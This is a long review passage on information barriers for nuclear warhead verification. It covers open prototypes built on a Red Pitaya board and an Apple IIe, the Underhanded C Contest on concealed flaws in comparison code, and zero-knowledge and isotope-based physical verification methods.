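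In *Testing And Verifying Information Barrier Methodology On Spent Fuel Assemblies*, Syed, Hustveit and colleagues (2021) ran the algorithm on data from used reactor fuel and compared it with PC-FRAM, an established program for isotopic analysis. The results mostly agreed. The exceptions were partly due to other radioactive nuclides in the fuel, which a host could deliberately add to a fake. Most of these researchers worked at institutes that had taken part in the Initiative, so the studies are better evidence of a partner re-examining its own work than of outsiders scrutinising a published design.

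### What joint design did for trust

Norway and the United Kingdom concluded that joint design can help both parties gain confidence in a device. They recommended starting with a thorough specification of the data to collect, the analysis to perform and every aspect of the hardware and software. Neither party receives a black box from the other this way, but both still need to authenticate the finished equipment and guard it afterwards, a process the two governments called "elaborate and time-consuming".

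In a December 2010 exercise at the Atomic Weapons Establishment, the British this time played the host and the Norwegians the inspectors, who had to plan how they would use a radiation detector with an information barrier. The host would not discuss how the warhead containers were made and withheld the building plans, so the inspectors could not tell whether something in the container or the room might deceive the detector. Better electronics would not have solved this problem, and the inspectors left without a suitable inspection strategy.

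The partners also came to distinguish trust from confidence. King's College London, which studied the question with them, defines trust as a positive expectation about another party's intentions, and confidence as a judgement based on evidence. Norway and the United Kingdom warn that inspectors who get to know their hosts may confuse the two. The same danger exists in joint design, because engineers who have worked together for eight years may reasonably trust one another, but that trust is not evidence about what is inside a particular unit.

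In 2015 the two governments still described their barrier as a research tool and expected several factors to make operational use difficult. They planned to publish detailed technical reports, and Kütt and Glaser confirm that the software and circuit diagrams are freely available.

### Princeton's $700 prototype

A group at Princeton University was concerned that each project had built its own hardware and software, so checking one device did little to establish trust in the next. In *Disarmament Hacking 2.0*, Kütt, Göttsche and Glaser (2016) proposed a cheap common platform that many people could buy, test and attack. Their prototype, the Information Barrier Experimental (IBX), compares gamma spectra with a template and uses the calibration method from TRIS.

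The IBX uses a Red Pitaya, a small commercial computer board designed for electronic measurement. The board's converter measures the voltage from the detector 125 million times a second, producing about 220 megabytes of data a second. Programmable logic keeps the latest 16,384 readings in a circular buffer and checks for pulses. When a pulse arrives, a C++ program collects 384 readings, covering about three microseconds, and adds them up. The sum is proportional to the energy of the gamma ray. Python scripts, running under Linux on a dual-core ARM processor, then calibrate the spectrum, compare it with the template and switch on the appropriate light.

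Two gamma rays that arrive within the same three microseconds can look like one ray of higher energy. At an average rate of λ rays per second, the chance of a second ray within an interval Δt is

p = 1 − exp(−λΔt),

or about 1% at 3,350 rays per second. The program discards pulses whose area is wrong for their height. In practice the prototype handled no more than about 3,000 pulses a second, mainly because of the time it took to write data to the memory card.

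The comparison itself takes about five lines of code. It uses a modified Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which in its standard form is

D = max |F_M(E) − F_T(E)|,

where F_M(E) and F_T(E) are the fractions of the counts in the measurement and in the template at or below energy E. The item passes if the largest gap between the two curves is below a threshold. Both curves always end at 1, so the standard test compares the shapes of the spectra and ignores the total number of counts. A smaller object with a spectrum of the same shape would pass.

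The team tested the device on a cobalt-60 source, then added a weak caesium-137 source that raised the count rate by about 7%. They made 50 one-minute measurements of each arrangement. D averaged 0.004 for the cobalt alone and 0.016 with the caesium, each with an uncertainty of 0.003. Kütt and colleagues report that a threshold of 0.010 reliably distinguished the two arrangements. This is a good result for $700 of equipment, but even 50 correct answers out of 50 would be compatible with a true error rate of about 6%. The group later measured kilogram quantities of nuclear material at a US government facility in Nevada, according to *Nuclear warhead verification* (2021) by Red Pitaya, the board's manufacturer. The company calls the results "very encouraging" but gives no error rates.

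The IBX would not yet satisfy a host because it saves templates and a list of individual pulses on its memory card, and checks for old templates when it starts. Kütt and colleagues found this convenient during development but acknowledge that it may be impractical in a real inspection. An inspector would mainly want to know how much of the device is open.

| Part of the IBX | Status |
|---|---|
| Control and comparison programs | Open source |
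| Red Pitaya's software and logic modules | Open source |
| Second circuit board, for detector power and front panel | Design published |
| High-voltage module on that board | Proprietary |
| Red Pitaya circuit board | Proprietary |
| Chip containing the processor and programmable logic | Proprietary |
| Bitstream that configures the logic | Proprietary |

Red Pitaya had raised money for its board by promising "open instruments for everyone", but Kütt and colleagues found that the hardware design was not entirely public and called the board an interim solution. The chip maker's tools turn the readable source code of the IBX's logic modules into a bitstream, the kind of configuration data that Sandia had to read back for NG-TRIS. A reader can study the source code but cannot easily confirm that the bitstream produces the same circuit.

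The design digitizes the detector's pulses immediately, so it does not need the separate amplifiers that earlier devices needed. But the amplifiers' work is now done inside a chip that the inspector cannot see into. The five-line comparison also depends on Python, Linux and a processor with more than fifty times the clock speed of the UK–Norway microcontroller. Kütt and colleagues suggest moving all the functions into programmable logic and removing the processor. That would eliminate most of the software, but the inspector would then rely even more on the bitstream.

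### A contest in dishonest code

Another question is whether a careful reader would notice a hidden switch in the published programs. The Underhanded C Contest, an annual competition to write code in the C programming language that looks innocent but secretly misbehaves, tested this in 2015. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, sponsored and helped design that year's challenge. Craver (2016), in *Results of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest*, reports more than 40 entries.

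The entrants had to write the function that compares a warhead's spectrum with a trusted template and returns yes or no. It had to work correctly on ordinary spectra but accept a fake under special conditions the host could arrange. Entries earned more points if the code was short and readable, and if the author could plausibly defend the flaw as a mistake.

About a third of the entries exploited the way computers handle undefined calculations, such as zero divided by zero, which give a special value called NaN ("not a number"). Any test of whether NaN is less than a number is false, so a program that rejects an item only when its similarity score is below the threshold will accept a score of NaN. In Philipp Klenze's entry, the score became NaN when one energy interval recorded roughly 1,700 counts or more. The host could ensure this by hiding a strong source with a single peak inside the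 fake.

Other entries depended on the state of the computer they ran on. One produced a false match if the clock ran backwards during the measurement, and another if the recorded owner of a log file was changed. Gregory Stewart's entry malfunctioned only after repeated measurements had used up a reserve of memory. Inspection experts told the organisers that they could not completely rule out such tampering, because of the question of who has physical custody of the machines.

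Linus Åkesson won with 66 lines of code in three files. In the readme, Åkesson (2015) warns that the documentation "may or may not be misleading". The program uses a conventional method, smoothing the two spectra, emphasising their peaks and calculating how closely they match. The deception depends on a single name, `float_t`, which sets how the computer stores a number. Each file looks correct on its own, but one uses the entry's own definition of `float_t`, which is eight bytes long, and another uses the definition in a standard mathematics library, which is normally four.

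As a result, the first part of the program passes on a list of eight-byte numbers, which the second part reads as four-byte numbers. The comparison covers only the lower half of the spectrum, and it misreads the counts there. Under the standard number formats, a count of 10 becomes about 2.6 and a count of 1,000 becomes about 4.5, so a hundredfold difference almost disappears. A host could leave a little fissile material in a fake and add another source that emits at higher energies. The added source would satisfy the program's check for a sufficiently strong spectrum, but the comparison would not cover it. The fake's small plutonium peaks would look much like large ones.

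Ordinary review practices could have caught this. A common rule requires every file to include the shared definitions for the functions it contains. Under that rule, the two meanings of `float_t` would have appeared in the same file, and the compiler would have stopped with an error. A reviewer could also change the counts in one energy interval at a time and see that the similarity score barely changes for intervals in the upper half of the spectrum. Ada compilers check that number types agree between files, so the UK–Norway team's Ada version has some protection against this trick. Assembly language has no such check, which weakens the argument that it is preferable because it is closer to the machine.

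A program can defeat the NaN attack by treating any result except a definite match as a failure. Reserving all memory at the start would have prevented Stewart's attack. Kütt and colleagues mention SPARK, a restricted form of Ada for software that must not fail. Its tools can prove that certain errors never occur, but somebody still has to state correctly what the program should do.

The contest shows that a reviewer can read a whole program without understanding everything it does, even when the program is only 66 lines long. It does not show how often reviewers would miss a hidden switch, because the judges knew that every entry contained one and nobody measured how many independent readers overlooked it. Finding a hidden switch may not settle the matter between governments. Åkesson (2016) explains in *Faking Fissile Material* that the author must be able to pass off the covert behaviour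 as a bug. An inspector who found it could demand a correction but would struggle to prove an intention to cheat.

### An open design and a verified unit

Even if a program contains no such tricks, inspectors also need to confirm that it is the one running in the device. The ATmega2560 stores its program in on-chip memory, so inspectors can only read it out for comparison through the chip they are trying to check. The published UK–Norway circuit diagram shows the connections to that chip's pins but not the circuitry inside it.

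The IBX's low cost makes random selection more useful. A hundred units at $700 each would cost about $70,000, so the parties could afford the large batch needed to deter a host from altering a single unit. A laboratory could also compare the units taken home and look for differences. But if someone had altered every chip in the batch in the same way, this comparison would reveal nothing. The laboratory would need the chip's true design as a reference, and the design of the Red Pitaya's main chip is proprietary. For their next prototype, Kütt and Glaser chose a much older processor whose circuit enthusiasts had already mapped down to the individual transistor.

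## A barrier built on a 1970s processor, 2017 to 2019

The older processor was the MOS 6502, an 8-bit chip from the 1970s that ran early home computers, games consoles and arcade machines. Kütt and Glaser (2017) presented a barrier built on the 6502 in *Vintage Verification*, a talk at the Chaos Communication Congress, a large gathering of hackers in Leipzig. They called the device IBX II and published a full account in 2019.

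Kütt and Glaser's slides explain that they liked the cheap detector and short comparison in Sandia's TRIS but wanted to avoid the processor in its later version, which had about four million transistors. They also wanted to avoid the UK–Norway device's second microcontroller, which timed the analogue circuit, and its built-in flash memory, which could leak information. The slides quote a Russian weapons expert who attended a demonstration at an American laboratory in the early 2000s: "All I see is a green LED with a battery connected to it."

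The 6502 has 4,237 transistors, 1,019 of which serve only as resistors, and runs at 1 MHz. The group used an Apple IIe from the early 1980s because it has thorough documentation and eight slots for expansion cards. They designed two cards, one to supply the detector with high voltage and the other to digitize its pulses. The program, written in assembly language, takes up about 4,000 bytes and needs less than 1,500 bytes of working memory. The group published both the code and the circuit diagrams, and Princeton Engineering's *Pac-Man-era microchip could help gobble up nuclear warheads* puts the cost of the designs at about $250.

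### One gamma ray's path through the device

When the sodium-iodide crystal absorbs all the energy of a 662-kiloelectronvolt (keV) gamma ray from caesium-137, it emits a flash of about 25,000 photons. A photomultiplier tube turns the flash into an electrical pulse, which the second card amplifies and smooths. Kütt and Glaser set the amplification so that a ray of 3,000 keV produces about 10 volts. The caesium ray therefore produces about 2.2 volts.

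A circuit holds the pulse's peak voltage steady while a converter chip, the AD1674, turns it into a 12-bit number, here about 903 out of 4,096. The conversion takes 10 to 15 microseconds. The processor reads only the eight most significant bits, which amounts to dividing by 16, and gets 56. It adds one to the count for channel 56, one of 256 channels, and a second read operation resets the trigger. The card's control logic has no microcontroller, only a few standard chips containing simple logic gates.

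The whole cycle takes about 50 microseconds, or 50 ticks of the processor's clock. A 6502 instruction takes at least two ticks, so the processor can run at most 25 per gamma ray.

Rays arrive at random, and some arrive while the device is still processing the previous one. Kütt and Glaser expect about 2,000 counts a second from a warhead one metre away. At that rate the chance of a second ray within 50 microseconds is

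1 − exp(−2,000 × 0.00005) ≈ 9.5%.

Some of these second rays go uncounted, and others can raise the held voltage and register as part of a single, more energetic ray. The first IBX needed only three microseconds per pulse, so the same formula gives 0.6% for it. The distortion affects the template and the measurement equally if their count rates match, so the parties would have to keep the same distance between the detector and the item.

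A measurement ends after 262,144 (2¹⁸) counts, which takes 131 seconds at 2,000 counts a second. If instead 2,000 rays arrive each second and the device misses those that come too soon after the previous one, the measurement takes about 144 seconds.

### From 256 channels to one number

The detector's response drifts, so channel 56 does not always correspond to the same energy. As in TRIS, thorium in welding rods around the crystal provides a reference peak at 2,614 keV. The program finds this peak with a binary search, repeatedly moving a window of fixed width until the average channel of the counts inside it matches the window's centre. It then rescales the spectrum to put the peak at channel 226, using only whole-number multiplication and division. A stored table corrects the remaining unevenness. The group has to create this table when it first assembles each unit, so two units may hold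 slightly different data even if neither has been tampered with. An inspector comparing them would have to allow for that.

Next, the program combines the 256 channels into 12 broad bands. In the version that Glaser and colleagues describe, each band covers 250 keV, so the caesium ray falls into the third. To calculate χ², the program squares the difference between measurement and template in each band, divides by the template's count and adds up the results. In an invented example with four bands and 1,000 counts, the second item contains an extra source that contributes 80 of its counts, all in band 2.

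| Band | Template | Genuine item | Item with extra source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 510 | 460 |
| 2 | 300 | 290 | 356 |
| 3 | 150 | 155 | 138 |
| 4 | 50 | 45 | 46 |
| **χ²** | | **1.2** | **14.9** |

For the genuine item, the four terms are 100/500, 100/300, 25/150 and 25/50, which add up to 1.2. For the other item, band 2 alone contributes 56²/300, or 10.5.

A systematic difference between two spectra makes χ² grow in proportion to the number of counts. With 262,144 counts instead of 1,000, the extra source in this example would raise χ² to about 100 even if it supplied only 1.3% of the counts. The comparison works with a few hundred counts, but Kütt and Glaser needed the larger total to locate the thorium peak, whose central channel collected only about 130 counts on average.

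Like the first IBX's test, the calculation ignores the strength of the spectra, in this case because every measurement stops at the same total number of counts. The welding rods partly make up for this because they emit radiation at a constant rate. If the host presented a smaller piece of the same material, the rods would account for a larger share of the counts and change the spectrum's shape. The group's plan to subtract background radiation could remove this protection.

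*Vintage Verification*, a 2018 conference paper by Glaser and Kutt, describes an inspection mode that only lights a green or red lamp and a demonstration mode that shows the spectrum and the value of χ². According to the 2019 account, the prototype displayed its results on a monitor. A host would want to remove the monitor and the demonstration mode before the device measured anything secret.

### Tests with cobalt and caesium

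Kütt and Glaser first compared the device with a modern commercial instrument, using the same crystal and small sodium-22 and caesium-137 sources. The two instruments produced essentially identical spectra. The caesium peak's width was 6.8% of its energy, a limit set by the crystal. The old electronics therefore did not reduce accuracy, at least with sources this weak.

The main test used a cobalt-60 source as the genuine item. For the fake, the group added a weak caesium-137 source four times as far from the detector as the cobalt. They measured each arrangement 150 times and set the χ² threshold at 100, a figure they call arbitrary. The two arrangements gave clearly separate results.

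Kütt and Glaser made the template by averaging 150 measurements of the cobalt source, and they appear to have used the same 150 as the genuine items in the test. They describe the valid items as the "reference items from above" and give a total of 450 measurements. The cobalt source, the fake, and the sodium and caesium comparison account for 150 each, which leaves no separate set for the template.

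Testing the method on the same measurements that produced the template improves the result only slightly, because each measurement contributes just 1/150 of the template. If random counting variation were the only source of error, the average χ² would be 10.9 for measurements included in the template and 11.1 for new ones. The more serious omission is a test on another day, after someone has moved the equipment and switched it off and on, or with a second copy of the device. An inspection would involve all of these changes.

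The test also did not involve nuclear material. Glaser and colleagues later reported 100 measurements of a 4.5 kg plutonium ball, all with χ² below 30, but the data come from a campaign in Nevada in August 2017. Glaser (2024) says in *Research Statement* that the team used the first IBX there. The plutonium results therefore support the 12-band comparison but are probably not evidence of how well the Apple performs.

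The plutonium data also show how strict the comparison is. The template has 110,029 counts in the first band and 88,437 in the second. Moving 1% of the first band's counts to the second would add about 25 to χ². Real warheads of one type might well differ by that much. Kütt and Glaser say the parties could adjust the bands and their weights, much as TRIS set separate tolerances.

### Three reasons to trust an old chip

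Kütt and Glaser argue that the 6502's age is a reason to trust it. Its designers could not have known that anyone would use it to inspect warheads, in a device whose hardware and software nobody had yet specified. Kütt and Glaser therefore consider it implausible that a flaw suitable for defeating such a device entered the chip forty years ago and has gone unnoticed since.

The argument is persuasive for the design but not for every chip made to it. Manufacturers still produce the 6502, and total production may have reached ten billion. The 2017 slides show five chips that the group tested, dated 1978, 1982, 1988, 2000 and 2012. Only the first two clearly predate the American work on information barriers. A government that wanted to rig a 6502 in 2012 would have known what inspectors might use it for, and it could also print an old date on a new chip. The argument therefore depends on proof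 of when each chip was made.

A second argument is that such a limited machine has no room for hidden functions. Glaser told Princeton Engineering that it would "basically" be impossible to build in a backdoor, though the 2019 paper says only "extremely difficult". Kütt and Glaser suggest that the inspector could supply the equipment, since it would be hard to leak anything through a device this limited. The usual rule is that the host supplies it.

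The weakness of this argument is that the secret, twelve 24-bit numbers, takes up only 36 bytes. The program leaves more than 90% of the Apple IIe's 64 kilobytes of memory unused. A hidden switch also needs very little code, perhaps a comparison and a jump. Extra instructions during counting would lengthen the 50-microsecond cycle and reduce the count rate, which an inspector might notice, but they could run unnoticed after the last count. Small size helps mainly because a reviewer can read all 4,000 bytes of the program.

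The third argument is that the chip's layout is public. The original design documents are not available, but a project called Visual 6502 photographed a chip at high resolution and worked out its full circuit. Others then built a working replica, the Monster 6502, out of individual transistors. Kütt and Glaser suggest that no other processor may be better understood at this level. That circuit gives a laboratory a reference design, which it would lack for the Red Pitaya's main chip. However, the reference describes the chip that was photographed, and chips from three manufacturers over 34 years need not all have the same layout. Kütt and Glaser's transistor count changed from 3,510 in 2017 to 4,237 in 2019.

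### The parts around the processor

These arguments do not automatically extend to the rest of the machine. The figure of 4,237 transistors covers only the processor. The type of memory chip used in home computers of that period needs at least one transistor per bit, so 64 kilobytes of memory contain more than half a million. Memory's regular pattern makes it easier to check than a processor, but inspectors still have to check it. The Apple IIe also has custom circuitry, which, as 8bitworkshop's *Apple ][+* explains, replaced the separate standard chips of earlier models. An inspector could have tested those standard chips one by one.

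A host that wants to pass off a fake may do better to rig the converter than the processor. A rigged converter could contain a modern circuit that recognises a trigger, such as the radioactive label that the VNIIA team had described in 2001. It would then ignore the real pulses and send numbers from a stored spectrum to the processor. The 6502 would calculate χ² correctly and pass the fake. Hackaday (2018) observed that nearly every part on this card could have come from a shop in the 1980s. That is true of the types of component, but the age argument requires the individual parts to be old. Engineers could build a slower converter from resistors and a comparator, which would be much easier to inspect.

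The high-voltage card uses a compact commercial module. Because the size of every pulse depends on the voltage, a rigged module could distort the spectrum, although the calibration would correct a steady change. Kütt and Glaser used the module mainly for safety and say they could easily replace it with separate components.

The software arrives on a 5¼-inch floppy disk. An inspector can compare the disk with a trusted copy, but would also have to make sure nobody swapped it afterwards. The host's concern is that the prototype can write spectra to the disk. Each spectrum takes 512 bytes, and an Apple disk of that period holds about 140 kilobytes, enough for more than 250 spectra. The group added this function for testing, and a device for real inspections could omit it.

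### Checking that a 6502 is genuine

The 2017 slides list four ways to show that a particular chip is genuine: X-ray imaging, forensic dating of the chip or its package, proof of where it came from, and logic tests. The slides suggest that only one of these has to work.

Logic tests are the weakest because they would miss a dormant switch, as Kouzes and Fuller had warned about functional testing in general. The 6502's main registers hold 54 bits. Trying all their combinations at a million a second would take more than 500 years and would still not cover a hidden counter.

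An X-ray could in principle check the chip without destroying it. The slides show an early X-ray image of a 6502 beside the optical photographs from Visual 6502, with the question of whether X-ray microscopy could achieve similar results. The 6502's features are about 600 times as large as those of a 14-nanometre chip, which makes its circuit far easier to trace. The team that X-rayed a more recent processor for IEEE Spectrum (2022) began by cutting a tiny cylinder out of it.

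A Hackaday reader objected that a manufacturer could hide modern circuitry inside an old-looking chip. If the 6502's features were shrunk from 8 micrometres to 14 nanometres, the entire processor would fit into a square about 7 micrometres across, smaller than a single feature of the original. An image sharp enough to confirm that the known circuit is present might therefore be too coarse to rule out a hidden one. Building both technologies into one chip would be difficult, but a weapons state has the resources to try.

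Dating a chip has a similar problem, because a new chip can be put in an old package. Provenance looks more promising. The group's 1982 example came from an Atari arcade machine, and inspectors could buy such machines from private owners whom the host could not have anticipated. The inspectors would then have to keep control of the chips until the inspection.

The known layout is most useful when combined with random selection. The inspector's laboratory can open its share of the chips and photograph every transistor, as Visual 6502 did. This destroys the chips, but they are cheap, and the laboratory has a realistic chance of finishing. It would still need images fine enough to find much smaller hidden circuits, but it would not have to take them through a sealed package.

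In 2019 Kütt and Glaser still listed X-ray comparison and proof of age as future work. They also suggested building a single-purpose computer from a 6502 or similar processor and a few memory chips, to eliminate the Apple's custom circuitry. Describing the project in 2024, Glaser said that IBX II "proved very reliable" but mentioned no completed X-ray check, proof of age or single-purpose board. Others may have tried these steps, and Glaser invited outsiders to do so. Glaser (2018), in *Hardware Security at the Limit*, asked hardware-security researchers for help, and a year later he described the device to Princeton Engineering as a benchmark that others should simplify or defeat.

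### Secrets on punched cards

The group carried out one of its plans, at least in part. *Punched-Out!!* (Barak, Glaser and colleagues, 2018) shows a prototype card that stores the template as holes, along with a manual card reader. The card holds 512 bits. The 12 template numbers take up 288 of these, the host fills 208 with arbitrary values, and the last 16 are a checksum for detecting reading errors. With the card, the template would exist in electronic form only while the device was switched on.

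The host measures one of its own warheads in private and punches the card. At the first inspection, the device reads the card and displays a 512-bit hash of its contents. This hash commitment lets the inspector check later that the card is unchanged without learning what is on it. The device then measures a reference warhead that the inspector trusts. If the warhead passes, both sides accept the card, and the device must display the same hash at every later inspection. The arbitrary values prevent the inspector from working out the template by hashing plausible spectra until one produces the same hash.

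A card also lets the host reveal part of the template without any electronics. The parties cover the card with a mask that has openings at agreed positions. One mask exposes the first six bits of each number. If these are all zero, every count is below 262,144, as it should be. Another mask exposes all of band 11, where the thorium peak dominates. Both sides know roughly what the welding rods should contribute there, so the inspector can check whether the host has hidden a source nearby to disturb the calibration. TRIS cannot reveal part of a template because it signs the template as a single block.

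The card is easy to inspect, but the hash is only as reliable as the device that calculates it. A rigged device could store the accepted hash and display it for any card. The inspector cannot check the calculation independently without seeing the secret. The host could also use the 208 arbitrary bits to send instructions to a rigged program, so a reviewer would have to confirm that the program uses them only for the hash.

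Kütt and Glaser had also considered putting the program on cards so that inspectors could see the code. At 64 bytes per card, the 4,000-byte program would fill 63 cards. The published prototype stores only the template on cards.

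## Measurements that need no trusted electronics, 2014 to 2020

The barrier built on the Apple IIe uses an old processor, the 6502, but it still records a warhead's spectrum and must keep that spectrum from leaking. In his 2018 talk to hardware-security researchers, Glaser presented this device alongside a more radical approach that his group had begun earlier. That approach keeps electronics out of the critical parts of the measurement and arranges the physics so that nobody records the secret.

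### Why some physicists avoided electronics

This approach starts from the view that no accepted method can prove an electronic system free of hidden vulnerabilities. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian, 2017) says that the absence of backdoors in an information barrier "may never be satisfactorily proven". *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections* (Philippe and d'Errico, 2020) says that even complete access to a sensor's electronics cannot completely rule out malicious circuits. Glaser and colleagues reported in 2020 that nobody had yet authenticated an information barrier. All these researchers were proposing alternatives and had an interest in making this point, but the history of the American devices supports the last claim.

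In a workshop paper, Glaser's group gave technical reasons for distrusting electronics. It was printed in the Institute of Nuclear Materials Management (INMM) volume *Information Analysis Technologies, Techniques and Methods for Safeguards, Nonproliferation and Arms Control* (2014). A manufacturer can sabotage a transistor by changing its dopants, the impurities that set its electrical behaviour, without altering the visible wiring. Laboratories in 2014 had no reliable way to detect this, and photographs of every transistor, such as those of the 6502, might miss it. Other sabotage takes effect only at a certain temperature or age, which an inspector's tests may not reproduce. The group accepted that the UK–Norway project had shown strong barriers were possible, but doubted that any electronic system would convince a "truly skeptical" party.

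### Detectors that start with a secret count

The same paper explains the alternative with marbles. A host has two cups and claims that both contain the same number of marbles, X, which is at most 100. The host prepares two buckets with 100 − X marbles in each. The inspector decides which cup to empty into which bucket, then counts the marbles in each bucket. If the host is honest, both buckets contain 100 marbles, as the inspector could have predicted, so the count reveals nothing about X. If the cups differ, there is at least a 50% chance that one or both buckets will not contain 100, however the host filled the buckets beforehand. A host who cheated every time would have about a 97% chance of being caught within five rounds.

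Cryptographers call this a zero-knowledge proof, because it shows that a claim is true and reveals nothing else. Glaser, Barak and Goldston applied the idea to warheads in 2014. A generator fires neutrons with an energy of 14 million electronvolts (MeV) through the warhead at an array of detectors. Thick or dense parts let fewer neutrons through, so the counts would normally form a picture of the inside. To prevent this, the host privately exposes each detector to neutrons before the inspection. This preload plus the count expected from a genuine warhead equals N_max, the count an unexposed detector would reach with nothing in the way. If the warhead is genuine, every detector therefore ends at N_max and the image is blank.

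The following example uses three detectors, invented counts and an N_max of 1,000.

| | Detector 1 | Detector 2 | Detector 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrons through the genuine item | 300 | 550 | 800 |
| Honest preload | 700 | 450 | 200 |
| **Genuine item, honest preload** | **1,000** | **1,000** | **1,000** |
| Neutrons through a fake | 450 | 550 | 800 |
| **Fake, honest preload** | **1,150** | **1,000** | **1,000** |
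| False preload made to suit the fake | 550 | 450 | 200 |
| **Fake, false preload** | **1,000** | **1,000** | **1,000** |
| **Genuine item, false preload** | **850** | **1,000** | **1,000** |

Random variation in a count of 1,000 is about 32, the square root of 1,000, so a total of 1,150 stands out clearly. The host could hide the fake with the false preload, but it has to present two sets of detectors, one meant for the fake and one for the trusted reference item, and the inspector decides on the spot which set to use on which item. If the inspector swaps them, the fake shows 1,150 and the reference item shows 850.

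Inspecting more items at once improves the odds. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, consider ten items, one of which is the reference. The host's best strategy is to submit nine fakes with nine false preloads and one honest preload. It escapes if the honest set happens to land on the reference item, which has a probability of 1/10. If the test also misses a mismatch 10% of the time, the total chance of escape is

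0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19.

A second, independent round would reduce it to about 4%.

Even the random variation in the counts could reveal the secret. If the preload were exactly 700 every time, repeated totals on detector 1 would vary by only about 17, the square root of 300, and the inspector could work back to the 300. Preloading with neutrons prevents this because the preload then varies at random too. Its variance of 700 adds to the other 300 to give 1,000, the same variance as on a detector with nothing in front of it.

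Random assignment does not prevent all cheating. A host could preload all the detectors to 1,000 and keep the generator from producing neutrons, and any object would pass. It could get the same result with preloaded detectors that no longer respond to neutrons. Under the protocol of Philippe and colleagues, both parties therefore monitor the neutron source with their own instruments. Afterwards the inspector picks some of the detectors, which the parties reset and expose again to check that they work.

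The secrecy also depends on the host making no mistakes. If it puts the wrong preload behind a genuine warhead, the totals will show part of the image it wanted to hide. The INMM paper describes this as a further deterrent to cheating, but notes that an honest host would need some safeguard against human error.

### The test with metal cubes

The Princeton group used bubble detectors, glass tubes of gel containing tiny droplets of a superheated liquid. When an energetic neutron strikes a droplet, the droplet can expand into a visible bubble that stays in place. Gamma rays have no effect. Ten minutes under high pressure turns the bubbles back into droplets.

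Philippe and colleagues placed seven of these tubes behind an arrangement of steel and aluminium cubes hidden under an aluminium hood. They added up ten exposures of about four minutes each to reach an N_max of 1,191 bubbles. The genuine arrangement gave totals consistent with random variation around that number. The test clearly exposed three of the four fakes, which had a reversed pattern, an extra steel cube or a missing one. The fourth had an aluminium cube in place of a steel one. A genuine item would deviate as far as this fake did about 1.3% of the time, so a test set to reject only 1% of genuine items would have passed it.

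The experiment tested the measurement but not the random assignment of preloads, and it used no nuclear material. Detecting subtler fakes would require counting many more bubbles. In the INMM paper's simulations, a 95% chance of detecting that lead had replaced 7% of an eight-kilogram tungsten object required a count of about 32,000. The 2016 group kept each exposure to about 120 bubbles because bubbles hide one another in photographs. At that rate, counting 32,000 would take about 270 exposures, or about 18 hours, although better counting methods could shorten this.

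*Nuclear disarmament verification via resonant phenomena* (Hecla and Danagoulian, 2018) identifies a more basic weakness. Fast neutrons interact in almost the same way with most heavy isotopes, so a pit made of reactor-grade plutonium might pass as a weapons-grade one. The Princeton group had proposed extra detectors beside the item to count the neutrons that plutonium emits when the generator is off, but the 2016 experiment did not include them.

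### Physical encryption

A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) focused on telling isotopes apart. Its paper *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues, 2016) proposed a method based on nuclear resonance fluorescence, in which a nucleus absorbs a photon of a characteristic energy and then emits one. A beam of photons with a wide range of energies passes through the warhead. The more of an isotope the warhead contains, the more photons it removes at that isotope's characteristic energies. The remaining photons strike a foil containing the same isotopes in amounts known only to the host, and detectors shielded from the warhead record what the foil emits.

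In simplified form, the height of an isotope's peak is proportional to

e^(−μD) · (1 − e^(−κX)),

where D is the thickness of the isotope in the warhead, X is its thickness in the foil, and μ and κ describe how strongly the materials absorb photons. Suppose the warhead lets through 50% of the photons at this energy and the foil converts 20% of those into a signal. The product is 0.10. A warhead that lets through 25%, with a foil that converts 40%, gives the same product. The inspector can compare a candidate with the reference item behind the same foil, but cannot separate the warhead's contribution from the foil's. To check the shape as well, the parties repeat the comparison at random angles and can change the foil each time.

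MIT News reported that, in simulations of a Soviet warhead, two 21-second measurements caught a standard set of fakes with a probability above 99.9%. The experiment by Vavrek and colleagues took about an hour per object. Their "warhead" consisted of depleted uranium plates between sheets of plastic, which stood in for explosives. In the fakes, lead replaced some or all of the uranium. The alarm threshold was three standard deviations. The fakes with all their uranium replaced scored between 7.9 and 10.7, and one with half replaced scored 4.6. The genuine object scored 1.7 when they measured it again the next day.

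These plates were much thinner than a warhead. Vavrek and colleagues estimate that a dedicated facility costing about $5 million could examine one uranium design in 15 to 20 minutes per angle, but would need about five hours for their hardest plutonium design.

### What an observer could still infer

The MIT method is not zero-knowledge, because the inspector sees a whole spectrum. One isotope produces several peaks, and each gives another equation containing the same unknown D. Vavrek and colleagues concede that an inspector might be able to solve these equations. They propose placing plates of the same materials, in secret thicknesses, in the beam. The inspector could then calculate only the combined thickness of warhead and plates, which is an upper limit for the warhead. They left the plates out of the experiment to keep the beam strong, so their results provide more evidence about detecting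 fakes than about secrecy.

Engel and Danagoulian (2019), in *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, used slow neutrons, which isotopes also absorb at characteristic energies. The neutrons passed through the object and a secret filter to a detector about 15 metres from the source. Their flight time t over the distance d gives their energy,

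E = ½m(d/t)²,

where m is the neutron's mass. A neutron of 10 electronvolts takes about 340 microseconds.

The reference object was a cylinder of 27 mm of molybdenum and 3 mm of tungsten, which stood in for the two main isotopes in weapons-grade plutonium. After about five minutes of measurement, the test rejected cylinders with the metals in the wrong proportions. Engel and Danagoulian also compared the cylinder with a square block of the same thickness. The two were indistinguishable from the front, as intended, but measurements at 45° and 90° told them apart. Genuine copies passed at all three angles. A hollow sphere might still pass for another with the same thickness but a different radius, unless the parties also move the objects off centre.

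Engel and Danagoulian do not claim that their method is zero-knowledge either, because the inspector can learn the combined contents of the object and the filter. In their simulations, a filter containing 1.8 kg of weapons-grade plutonium left the possible mass of the pit anywhere between zero and well above the critical mass (the amount that can sustain a chain reaction), which is little use to anyone trying to copy the design.

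Danagoulian told MIT News that "You can't hack the laws of nature", which is a good argument for the host, because its secret is already disguised when it reaches the electronics. The inspector still depends on the detector and its timing circuits, which a saboteur could rig to replay the spectrum of a genuine item. But since the data are encrypted, the inspector's side could supply this equipment. Engel and Danagoulian suggest that the inspector bring n copies and the host take apart all but two. If exactly two copies are rigged, both escape examination with a probability of 2/[n(n − 1)], or about 2% for ten copies. A single rigged copy among ten would escape one time in five.

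### Making the template public

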